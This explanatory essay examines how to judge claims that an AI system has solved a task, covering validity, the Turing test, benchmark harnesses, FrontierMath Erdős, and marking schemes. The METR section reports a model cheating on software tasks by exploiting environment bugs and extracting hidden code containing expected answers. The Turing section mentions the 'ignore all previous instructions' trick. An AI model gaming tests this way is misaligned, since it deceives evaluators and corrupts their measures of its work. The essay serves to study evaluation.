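# Judging whether an AI system has solved a task: who is qualified, and how the criteria should be set

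## What it takes to say that an AI system has solved a task

The claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has solved a task, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem, has five parts. The task is the job and the conditions under which the system did it. The success criterion is the stated condition that an output must meet to count as a success. The evidence is whatever outputs and records someone collected. The judge is the person, panel or program whose verdict on an output counts. The declaration is the statement that announces the result to others. Two people can agree on exactly what a system produced and still disagree about whether it solved the task, because they differ on one of these parts.

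Suppose a company needs a German supply contract in English, and an AI system produces a twelve-page translation. The criterion is that the English must impose the same obligations as the German, and the judge is a lawyer who works in both languages. The translation fails because she finds one error. The German requires the buyer to report defects within fourteen days, but under the English the buyer "may" report them.

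Changing one part of this example can change the verdict. If the task had been to translate only the price schedule, which contains no slip, the system would have succeeded. If the criterion had been fluent and complete English, all twelve pages would have passed. An English editor who reads no German would have passed them even under the lawyer's criterion, because "may report" is good contract English. The verdict also depends on the evidence, since the lawyer might never have seen the slip if the company had run the system five times and shown her only the best version. The legal department could truthfully declare that the draft needs one correction, but the vendor could not claim to have solved legal translation, even if this contract had been flawless.

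The editor's verdict is a false pass, which means the judge accepts a bad output. In a false fail, the judge rejects a good one. A program would do this if it compared the translation with a stored version and marked "terminate" wrong because the stored version has "cancel". Validity is how far a result supports the claim someone draws from it. The vendor's sentence has a validity problem even if the lawyer made no mistakes.

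Agreement is how often judges give the same verdict on the same output. Suppose two lawyers check the same 100 clauses, each passes 90 of them, and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had each passed 90 per cent of the clauses at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (81 that both passed and one that both failed). Their actual agreement is 8 clauses above chance out of a possible 18, so their agreement after correcting for chance is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Judges who agree can also both be wrong, for example if they both overlook the word "may" in a clause.

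### Three things that people call "solved"

The narrowest claim is that a system has solved a single item, such as answering one exam question or fixing one bug in a program. This is often easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether the system will solve the next item.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items on which researchers compare systems, and people call it solved when the best scores come near the maximum, but such scores don't settle whether the systems have the underlying ability. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, which its designers built from sentence pairs such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" for "feared". A reader needs general knowledge to see that "they" refers to a different group in each sentence, and the designers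 hoped that word statistics alone would not be enough. Language models then reached around 90 per cent on one standard set. The researchers who reviewed those results asked for more probing tests rather than concluding that machines now had common sense. Cohn also reports a requirement he calls "headroom", that the level counted as success should really indicate human-level performance. A speech recogniser can score within a few points of people on a test set and still fail to understand speech in arbitrary settings.

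An open problem has no known answer to compare a proposed solution with. Cohn's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. He says only that it is claimed to have solved a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology. Whether such a claim holds depends on what the field meant by the problem, and specialists have to decide that.

### The Turing test: an early criterion and a late dispute

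Stating a criterion long before any machine can meet it does not always prevent later disputes. The Turing test is the best-known example.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman, out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. This criterion compares the machine with the man, so anyone who applies it literally must first measure how often a man succeeds in the original game.

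Later in the paper, Turing gave the numbers that most people remember. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, would pick out the machine correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the game, points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000 and not part of the criterion. Others have read it as a pass mark, which a machine meets if it fools 30 per cent of interrogators in five minutes.

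In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman met that 30 per cent mark, and people hailed it as the first computer to pass. The result did not settle a bet made in 2002, in which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass by 2029 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat on a three-person committee or choose someone to fill it, and the third member holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

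To win under these rules, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils. The rules don't require the judges to be experts. They are stricter about who picks the judges and how much time the judges have, and a committee representing both sides runs the procedure.

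The Daily Dot reported at the time that Goostman's five-minute chats fell far short of these terms. Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own chat with Goostman and judged the program inadequate. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), a note on the $20,000 bet, he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The most careful claim that an AI system has passed the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025). Each interrogator chatted on a split screen for up to five minutes with two "witnesses" at once, one human and one machine, and then had to say which was the human. This three-party form is harder for the machine to pass than a chat with a single partner, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In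 earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

The judges were lay people: 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games. Some models received only background facts and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a control, the researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

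| Machine witness in Jones and Bergen | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

They counted a model as passing if interrogators mistook it for a human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. By that standard both models passed with the persona. Without it, both passed with the Prolific workers and failed with the undergraduates. A pass mark of 30 per cent, taken from Turing's prediction, gives the same split for the models without a persona, so in that condition only the choice of judges changed the verdict.

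A problem with a criterion of "no significant difference" is that it is easier to meet with less data. LLaMa's 45 per cent among undergraduates comes from 108 games, which gives a simple 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 55 per cent. Jones and Bergen answer that the interrogators reliably spotted ELIZA, so the experiment could detect a large difference. The problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5's result, which is well above 50 per cent in both groups.

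Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. That is a strange way to pass a test of whether people can tell a machine from a person. The researchers concede that this looks like failure in one sense, but they reply that real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so a machine may seem more human than most people, much as it might write better code than most. This reply seems fair if the claim is that the machine can stand in for a person unnoticed, but weaker if the claim is that it behaves as people do.

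The system that passed was a model plus a persona prompt, which supplied a human-written idea of how to seem human. Jones and Bergen picked the prompt and the two models because they had done best in an exploratory round with five prompts and seven models. They argue, correctly, that every program needs instructions from somebody. Still, the human witnesses had no such coaching, and the researchers allow that people might have matched the model if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take.

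The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked questions of knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. The researchers did not recruit experts, pay judges for being right or let them practise with feedback. It is unclear how much expertise would have helped. Judges' self-reported knowledge of language models did not predict their accuracy, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in which a model passed in Finnish, attributes the model's success partly to judges who underestimated what such a system could do. Self-reported knowledge may be a poor measure of whether people's expectations are realistic. If the Finnish study's explanation is right, the same model could fail once judges have a more accurate idea of what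 it can do.

To meet the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of exactly fifteen minutes with new Prolific workers. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. This answers the objection, at least for these judges, but it doesn't settle the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, which requires two-hour conversations.

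The deepest disagreement is about the test's validity. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* reported the result alongside AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's earlier point, made in the journal Science, that sounding fluent is "not conclusive proof of general intelligence". *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on detecting deception by AI, goes further and denies that anyone solved the test. It argues that the test relied on fluent text being a scarce sign of thought, and that fluent text is now everywhere. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines can now pass but disagrees that passing teaches nothing about AI. He blames much of the criticism on a later reinterpretation of the test by Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author. Jones and Bergen lean towards calling it a test of humanlikeness. Their data support this view,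 since interrogators explained their verdicts by style and manner far more often than by knowledge, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it too rude to be an AI.

*AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported the result in The Week, with a summary line adding that two models had convinced people they were human. Neither the headline nor the summary line mentions the persona, the lay judges or the time limit. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in chats of five to fifteen minutes, some language models given a persona that researchers had selected for the purpose were at least as likely as a real person to convince lay interrogators they were human.

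Turing specified only that the interrogator should be "average", and he offered both a comparison and a forecast, which later readers conflated. These two problems account for much of the dispute over his test. They also bear on any claim that an AI system has solved a task, because someone must decide who is qualified to judge the claim and how to set the criterion.

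## Deciding what counts as success before the test

People were still arguing about Turing's pass mark when chatbots began to reach it. To avoid that kind of argument, someone has to settle the criterion before the test. A sensible order is to write down the claim, name the ability it is about, choose something observable that will count as success, and then fix the conditions under which the system has to achieve it. When a benchmark already exists, people may be tempted to start at the third step and work out afterwards what the score might mean.

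### From a claim to a criterion

A claim is ready for testing when someone can say what result would make it false. The claim "Our system has solved legal translation" becomes testable if it is restated as "Our system translates German supply contracts, and a bilingual lawyer finds no change to the parties' obligations in at least 95 out of 100."

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on its wording. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Little more evidence is needed to claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap, but much more is needed to claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The paper quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in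 1955 that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". A test that is poor evidence of reasoning can therefore still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

Naming the ability a test is meant to measure shows how much the tester must infer from the score. A tester can observe accuracy on textbook questions directly, but has to infer mathematical reasoning from it. Psychologists call an ability that can't be observed directly a construct. A claim about a construct needs construct validity, which means that the score reflects that ability and not something else. Part of the evidence is that different tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of the many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, whose scores should converge if they all measure the same thing.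 The scores should also not correlate with measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If a "reasoning" score rises and falls with a model's memory for published answers, the test may be measuring memory instead.

The content validity of an observable criterion depends on whether the test items cover everything the claim covers. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as an example, a set of expert-written, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that a system answers such questions accurately is the easiest to support, because GPQA measures that directly. The main doubt is whether the questions leave out parts of those subjects. A developer who claims that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher score on a doctoral qualifying exam needs criterion validity, which is evidence that the two scores are correlated. A claim of general reasoning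 ability also needs construct validity, which a GPQA score alone does not establish.

The last step is to fix the conditions of the test. These include which tools the system may use, what harness it runs in (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and budget), and how much money and time it gets. They also include how many attempts it may make, whether the first or the best one counts, whether a person may help, and which methods are forbidden. A result under one set of conditions supports a claim about another only if it has external validity, meaning that it would also hold under the new conditions.

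Announcements of AI results often leave out information needed to judge them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in a 2026 lecture on AI and open mathematical problems. He said that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. He added that they often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost, and that it is unclear how far mathematicians guided the system or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

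Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the result. A criterion can measure what it should and still cause harm if, for example, developers start training their systems specifically to pass the test. Whoever sets a criterion should therefore ask beforehand how people will use a passing result.

### What benchmark designers leave undone

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* to find out how well researchers carry out these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts chose the final set and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

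About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent drew all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27 per cent drew some of their items that way. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed.

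These percentages are uncertain. Only 46 papers had a second reviewer, and the average agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance, was a modest 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers quote most. But the shortfall in statistical testing is large enough that it would remain even if many papers were miscoded.

One of their examples shows how a criterion can fail to match the ability it is meant to measure. AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles awkward numbers. A perfectly accurate answer key would not fix this, because the fault lies in how the benchmark's makers chose the questions.

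Bean and colleagues use their findings to draw up an eight-part checklist, which recommends that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, sample items properly, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They apply the checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school word problems, and judge the benchmark a generally valid measure of school mathematics. They have more reservations about citing it as evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also score markedly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

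### Three results that depended on the conditions

In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and got three very different results. METR reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

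The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40). The time horizon was over 270 hours if the attempts counted as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if they were excluded.

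The 11.3-hour figure supports a claim about how much acceptable work the model delivers in this harness and with these instructions. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The figure of over 270 hours reflects how often the model can get its work accepted by any means, which could interest test designers but doesn't measure programming skill. The 71-hour figure would be the natural estimate of skill if the model had cheated at random, but throwing out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed scoring rule doesn't remove the problem.

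In the second case, the two verdicts came out on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Its makers, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 per cent in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in a second harness, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

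The two figures also differ in reasoning effort, since Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the maximum and 99.9 per cent two levels below it. But the harness affected the score far more than the effort did. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, more than at any effort in the Standard harness.

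OpenAI had made the case for the richer harness some weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI argues that customers use the models with these settings, so a test without them measures something nobody uses. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to manage with one.

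Each has a point, since they are defending different claims. The 62.7 per cent supports a comparison of Astra with other models under the same simple interface. That interface is the same for everyone, but it may still handicap some models more than others, if they rely more on reasoning that it discards. The 99.9 per cent supports a claim about Astra together with OpenAI's own memory management. So does the finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, which comes from the same harness. (The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level.)

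The most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still impressive.

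In the third case, the test limits budgets and attempts. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős from 68 open conjectures, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a formal language that lets a proof checker verify every step. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and that four other models solved none.

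Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. A third count, of problems solved by anyone, with or without AI, had reached 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

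The count of 2 is evidence of what Astra does alone, at a stated price and on the first attempt. Of the three counts, only this one lets a reader compare models or estimate the chance of success on a similar problem. The count of 5 shows that the model could solve those five problems, but it gives no success rate, because Epoch tried some problems more often than others and with different budgets. The count of 17 describes the state of mathematics and is very weak evidence about any particular model.

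Adamczewski and Bloom's paper shows why it helps to fix the budget before the test. In the official run, Astra solved a third problem, probably the oldest open problem Erdős had posed, dating from 1931. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had charged its work at a cheaper model's rates. At the real prices the solution cost $405, which was $105 over the limit, so Epoch left it out of the score. If the limit had not been set in advance, it would have been hard to justify excluding the most famous result in the set for going over by that amount. The correction is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because Astra paced its work by a budget display that showed too much money left.

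### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A criterion can also go wrong when the conditions are fixed and public. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models (language models that write out long chains of thought before answering) four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step. They ran 25 samples of each puzzle on models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

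The models' accuracy fell to near zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size, although their budget allowed much more reasoning. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. It pointed out that the Apple team had counted failures on unsolvable puzzles against the models, since River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. It also argued that long Hanoi solutions run into output limits, and that models sometimes write that they are cutting the list of moves short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though in only a few trials.

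In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lawsen's reply a put-on with several mathematical errors. The Decoder reported that Lawsen himself described it as a joke. The reply's objection about output length is also weak. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, an 8-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. A corrected version of the reply acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early on their own.

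The River Crossing objection is correct whatever Lawsen intended, but it doesn't refute the Apple result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave the most useful answer by running the tests again in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was much less of a constraint. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini was not among the models in the Apple study, so these results can't show how those models would have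 done on a fairer test.

The remaining disagreement is about which ability was being tested. RCR Wireless (2025) conceded the River Crossing flaw but defended Apple, arguing that a model that writes a Hanoi program may just be recalling one it has seen. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without its tools when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Lawsen's program is a good solution if the claim is that an AI system can solve the puzzle, but it doesn't count if the claim is that a model can carry out a long procedure exactly and unaided, because that rules out running code.

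Shojaee and colleagues' own data best fit the claim about carrying out a procedure, namely that certain models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long, exact sequences of moves. The models did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm, which suggests that much of the trouble lay in executing the steps rather than finding them. The conclusion about reasoning in general needed evidence from other kinds of task, and the researchers concede in the paper that their puzzles are "a narrow slice" of reasoning.

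### Who should set the criterion

Developers know best how their systems work, and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows that this knowledge matters. An outsider can easily choose a setting without understanding its effect and badly impair a model's performance. But a developer also benefits when its system passes, and it can choose among many settings after seeing the scores. A benchmark's designer can hold every company to the same conditions, but may become attached to a design that no longer measures what it was meant to.

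Independence from the developer is also a matter of degree. METR wrote its own scoring rule, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark, although Epoch AI owns and develops the newer FrontierMath: Open Problems independently.

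Members of a profession can judge how valuable a success in their field would be. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the Erdős problems, required that each solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an editorial board of mathematicians who help rate the significance of each problem in the Open Problems set. These judgements, which no engineer could make, also reflect taste. Bloom calls his selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of his problems concern one topic that he and Erdős both favoured.

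Users know which job they need done. The company with the German contract doesn't care how a system scores on a translation benchmark if the system's translation weakens the buyer's duty to report defects. The German supplier loses most from that error despite never having chosen the system, which is why the people affected should be consulted too. Salaudeen and colleagues list feedback from such stakeholders as evidence of consequential validity. They also note that the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk, so a badly chosen criterion can leave people who have never used the model unprotected. The people affected can say which errors are intolerable, even if they usually can't write a technical test.

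These groups should share the job. Users and the people affected should say what counts as a success and which failures matter, with the profession's help where the work is specialised. An independent evaluator should turn that into conditions and publish them. The developer should be able to request a second run with its own settings, under a separate label, as ARC Prize now allows. But the developer should not have the final say on a criterion by which others will judge its product.

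### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic names something that machines can't do. When a machine does it, the sceptic says that it never required intelligence and names something else. If this can go on for ever, no evidence could change the sceptic's view.

One argument for revising a criterion after the test is that a system's success can show the criterion was a poor proxy, as happened with the Winograd sentences. Nobody could have known before testing how far a model would get on them with word statistics alone, and it would be odd to forbid people to learn from the result.

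Some revisions to a criterion after a system has met it are legitimate, and others are evasion. A revision is evasion if the only objection to the old criterion is that a system met it. It is legitimate if the person making it first records that the system met the old criterion, then names a defect that would have counted just as much if the system had failed, and publishes the new criterion before the next result comes in.

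ARC Prize does fairly well under this rule. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is being consistent when it says that Astra is not AGI. It reports that Astra meets the standard, and it admits that it had expected efficiency in the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines. It criticizes the games for having fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world, and that criticism would have been just as true if Astra had scored zero. But ARC Prize hasn't yet published its next criterion. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it hasn't said what test result would convince it that a system had that ability.

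On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI changed its policy on when an Open Problem counts as solved if people and an AI system worked on it together. It posted a dated notice that also describes the earlier policy, so readers can tell which rule applied to which result.

Developers can also change the criteria after a test, usually in their own favour. OpenAI looked into the ARC-AGI-3 settings because its models had scored badly. But it published the old score next to the new one, and the defect it named, that the harness discarded the model's reasoning, would affect any model that depends on such reasoning. The revision is therefore fair for a claim about the product. In its launch post for Astra, however, OpenAI says the model reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9 per cent, and a reader who sees only that sentence may take it for a result in the Standard harness.

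One correction to the Apple study is to remove the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. Anyone should accept this, since no system could have passed them. The other is Lawsen's request for a program instead of a list of moves. This tests a different ability, so the result should be reported alongside the original one without replacing it.

### A claim sheet

All of this fits on one page, which the person making a claim should fill in before the test and publish with the result. The example below uses Astra's official run on FrontierMath Erdős, with details from Adamczewski and Bloom. If an announcement doesn't contain enough to fill in a row, the reader can ask for the missing information.

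| Entry | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra can settle some important open Erdős problems for at most $300 each |
| Ability | Solving a given research problem and writing the solution as a formal proof |
| Task | 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026 |
| Success criterion | A complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation |
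| Judge | Comparator, a proof checker from the organisation that develops Lean |
| Who set the criterion | Bloom chose the problems; Epoch AI set the conditions |
| Tools | Lean and its mathematical library, Python, computer algebra, an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 |
| Harness | A published agent program that lets the model keep notes and delegate work to copies of itself |
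| Budget | $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |
| Attempts | One per conjecture, with all 68 outcomes in the score |
| Human help | None during an attempt |
| Forbidden methods | Internet access, changes to the statement of the conjecture, unproved assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms |
| Result that would refute the claim | No conjecture solved within the budget |
| Result | 2 of 68 |
| Departures from the plan | Epoch AI metered the run at another model's lower prices, recalculated the costs afterwards and excluded one solution that had cost $405 |
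| Known weakness | A model may find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it |
| Claims the result does not support | That Astra can solve most open problems, that it can find good questions, or that it would solve the same share with a larger budget |
| Planned revision | For later models, leave out any conjecture that somebody solved before the model's training data ends |

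## Writing the marking scheme and setting the pass mark

A proof checker can settle an Erdős conjecture with a single yes or no. Most professional work can't be checked this way, because a report, for example, can have the right figures and the wrong recommendation. To judge such work, someone has to write a marking scheme that lists what matters and how much each item is worth. They also have to set a pass mark, which is the score, or the success rate over many attempts, at which people call the task solved.

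### How experts build a scheme

Experts usually start by doing the task, or by studying a good answer to it, and list what an acceptable answer must contain. They split each requirement until a judge can answer it with yes or no. Two lawyers could mean different things by "the translation is accurate", but they would have little to argue about in "the English obliges the buyer to report defects within fourteen days". Next, the experts give each requirement a weight. Then they try the scheme on real outputs, look for good work that loses marks and bad work that earns them, and rewrite the criteria responsible.

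*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed these steps unusually thoroughly. It tests whether an AI system can reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference, writing all the code from scratch. One of each paper's original authors helped to write its marking scheme, which took several weeks per paper. Each scheme is a tree. The top requirement is that the system has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the branches divide this into narrower requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under fifteen minutes. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these narrowest requirements, each marked pass or fail. Some cover whether the code for an experiment looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper.

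PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance relative to the other requirements on the same branch, not by its difficulty. A branch's score is the weighted average of its parts. For example, if a paper has two contributions, one with a weight of 2 that scores 50 per cent and one with a weight of 1 that scores 80 per cent, the paper scores 60 per cent.

In *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, so an answer can lose points for harmful content as well as miss points for omissions. Suppose an answer can earn 7 points for one piece of good advice and 3 for another, but loses 6 for a dangerous one. An answer that contains all three scores 4 out of 10. For a smaller version of the benchmark, the researchers used 34 standard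 criteria and applied each one to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was relevant.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Google DeepMind, covers office and technical work, such as reading building plans or X-rays and producing a report. Each of its 200 tasks was written by someone with at least five years in the profession, who spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the problem and writing the scheme. A second expert in the same job reviewed the result. The tasks have 14,284 criteria in total, about 71 per task, weighted from 1 to 5. Nearly every criterion comes with a note on where to find the right answer in the files. These notes are worth the trouble because they let a third person check the scheme when somebody disputes a mark.

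PaperBench hides the marking scheme from the system so that the system can't write its submission to fit the criteria. This is sensible, but the instructions then need to indicate everything that will be marked. Otherwise, the marking partly tests whether the system can guess what the examiner wanted. To address this, PaperBench gives the system a page of clarifications from each paper's authors, including which parts of the paper it can ignore.

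### Experts write different schemes for the same question

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school case studies. An AI model drafted the marking scheme for each question from the instructor's solution. To check these drafts, three people with experience of grading such cases each wrote schemes for the same ten questions before seeing the AI's versions. All three worked from the same case and the same instructor's solution.

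The graders' schemes had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two schemes for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. Schemes of equal length could still have contained different criteria. For each question, the graders then used their own schemes to mark the same AI-written answer. Fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

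Ten questions and three graders make a small sample, but the result contrasts strikingly with MKA's. In MKA, three experts separately marked outputs from 50 tasks, and pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8 per cent of the criteria (before any correction for chance). The business graders had to decide what to look for, whereas the MKA experts only had to say whether an output met a criterion that somebody else had written. The MKA study also kept to the more heavily weighted criteria, which mostly check stated values and formats. Precise wording can remove nearly all disagreement from the marking, but people still disagree about what deserves a mark. That disagreement arises when the criteria are written, so a reader who sees only the score will not notice it.

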